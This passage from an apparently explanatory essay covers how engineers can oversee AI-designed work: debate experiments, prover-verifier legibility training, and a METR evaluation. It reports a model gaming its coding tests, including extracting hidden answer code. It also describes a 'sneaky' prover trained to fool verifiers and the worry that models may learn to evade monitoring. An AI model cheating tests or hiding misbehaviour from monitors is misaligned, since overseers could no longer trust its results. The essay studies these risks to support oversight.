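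A related method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. In a 2024 study led by Akbir Khan, people who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. An earlier experiment led by Alicia Parrish found that debates between people did not improve the accuracy of judges who had little time.

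The judges in the story experiments lacked information because they could not read the text. A reviewer of an advanced design could have every drawing and still not understand the design. Debaters could also quote the story to support their claims, but there may be no such text to settle a dispute about how a new alloy ages.

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied a gap in ability more directly, using games between language models. They considered an overseer 400 Elo points weaker than the other system, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%. They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only 10% of the time when the stronger system had hidden a flaw in a program, which is closer to the problem a design reviewer faces.

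These figures come from older models and fairly small tasks, so they do not show how well today's critics would review a chemical plant design. Newer critics are probably better, but the designers have improved too, and a critic's success depends on how capable it is relative to the designer.

### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can train an AI designer to produce work that is easier to check, instead of improving the reviewer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They called a solution legible if people could tell whether it was correct. Legibility in this sense is narrower than understanding why a design works, since a person can check a solution without knowing how the model found it.

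Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Paid reviewers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The researchers then trained the models in a game with several rounds. A small model called the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles:

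- As a "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
- As a "sneaky" prover, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The next round began by training a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including those that had fooled previous verifiers. Ideally, the result would be complete, meaning that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It would also be sound, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. The researchers aimed only to approximate this ideal, since real models and people both make mistakes.

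Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Human reviewers also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though training had used only a small model as the judge. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

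Training worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, having used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of its computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, a supervisor with the same abilities as the designer is not always the best one for this kind of training, which complicates Christiano's reply.

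Engineers can't yet rely on this method for designs. The researchers knew the correct answer to every problem, but engineers don't have such answers for a new bridge. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to find, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. A verifier not trained against such a prover might miss its mistakes.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

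In its June 2026 evaluation, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. The result depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

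| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the range in the second row is so wide. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

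An engineer who accepts designs because they pass a set of tests can't be sure whether the designs meet the specification or the AI system only found a way to satisfy the tests. Counting detected cheating as failure is the cautious choice, but it doesn't address cheating that nobody detects. The engineer should examine how a sample of designs passed, as well as why others failed, and keep the final acceptance tests where the AI system can't see or change them.

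Physical tests are harder to cheat. A steel bracket behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so a load test on a separate machine is still good evidence. But a product that contains software can behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, and an AI-proposed controller needs similar checks in normal use.

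METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But if future models show much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. An engineer should be equally careful if the number of problems detected in a design agent's behaviour suddenly falls from 20 to none, and should treat this as good news only if there is separate evidence that the detector still works.

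### When reviewers can't judge a design

If reviewers can't judge a design even with AI help, they might approve only designs whose evidence does not depend on following the designer's reasoning or trusting the designer. The adder would qualify because a simple program can check its proof. A lamp bracket could qualify if engineers have tested it to destruction and a separate cable would catch the lamp. The new electricity market would not qualify, except perhaps as a small trial that the government could end. If work on guaranteed safe AI succeeds, more designs would qualify.

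A rule that permits only certain classes of design is easy to enforce, because reviewers can tell whether a design belongs to a permitted class without understanding every detail. But it also removes many of the benefits of a capable designer, and the most valuable proposals may well fall outside the permitted classes.

A less restrictive option is to require simpler designs and accept some loss of performance. A client could ask for standard components, few connections between modules, and forces that an engineer can estimate by hand. If a bracket designed this way is 10% heavier than the best opaque one, the extra weight is a legibility tax, which may be worth accepting for a part that hangs over a pavement. The client should still test reviewers on simple-looking designs with planted faults, because an AI system that learns to please reviewers may produce designs that only appear easy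 to follow. As with testing times, a requirement for simpler designs would be more likely to survive competition if it applied to the whole industry.

For some designs, neither option is enough, and the remaining choice is not to build. Suppose a plant would produce benefits worth £10 million a year, but an accident could cause £100 billion of damage. On expected costs alone, the plant is worth running only if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 10,000 a year. It would take about 30,000 plant-years without an accident to support that figure, so the owner would need other evidence. If reviewers can't follow the design and no proof covers the accident, the owner has no good grounds for claiming the chance is low enough.

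Refusing a design also means going without its benefits, which matters especially when the design is a medicine or a safer reactor. And refusal prevents harm only if the people who refuse control whether the design gets built. An owner who decides not to build a plant prevents any accident there, but Yudkowsky points out that a developer who doesn't build a dangerous AI system doesn't stop others from building one a few years later. A refusal doesn't have to be permanent, though. People can ask the AI for a version they can check, and reconsider the original if someone later finds a way to test or prove what it would do.
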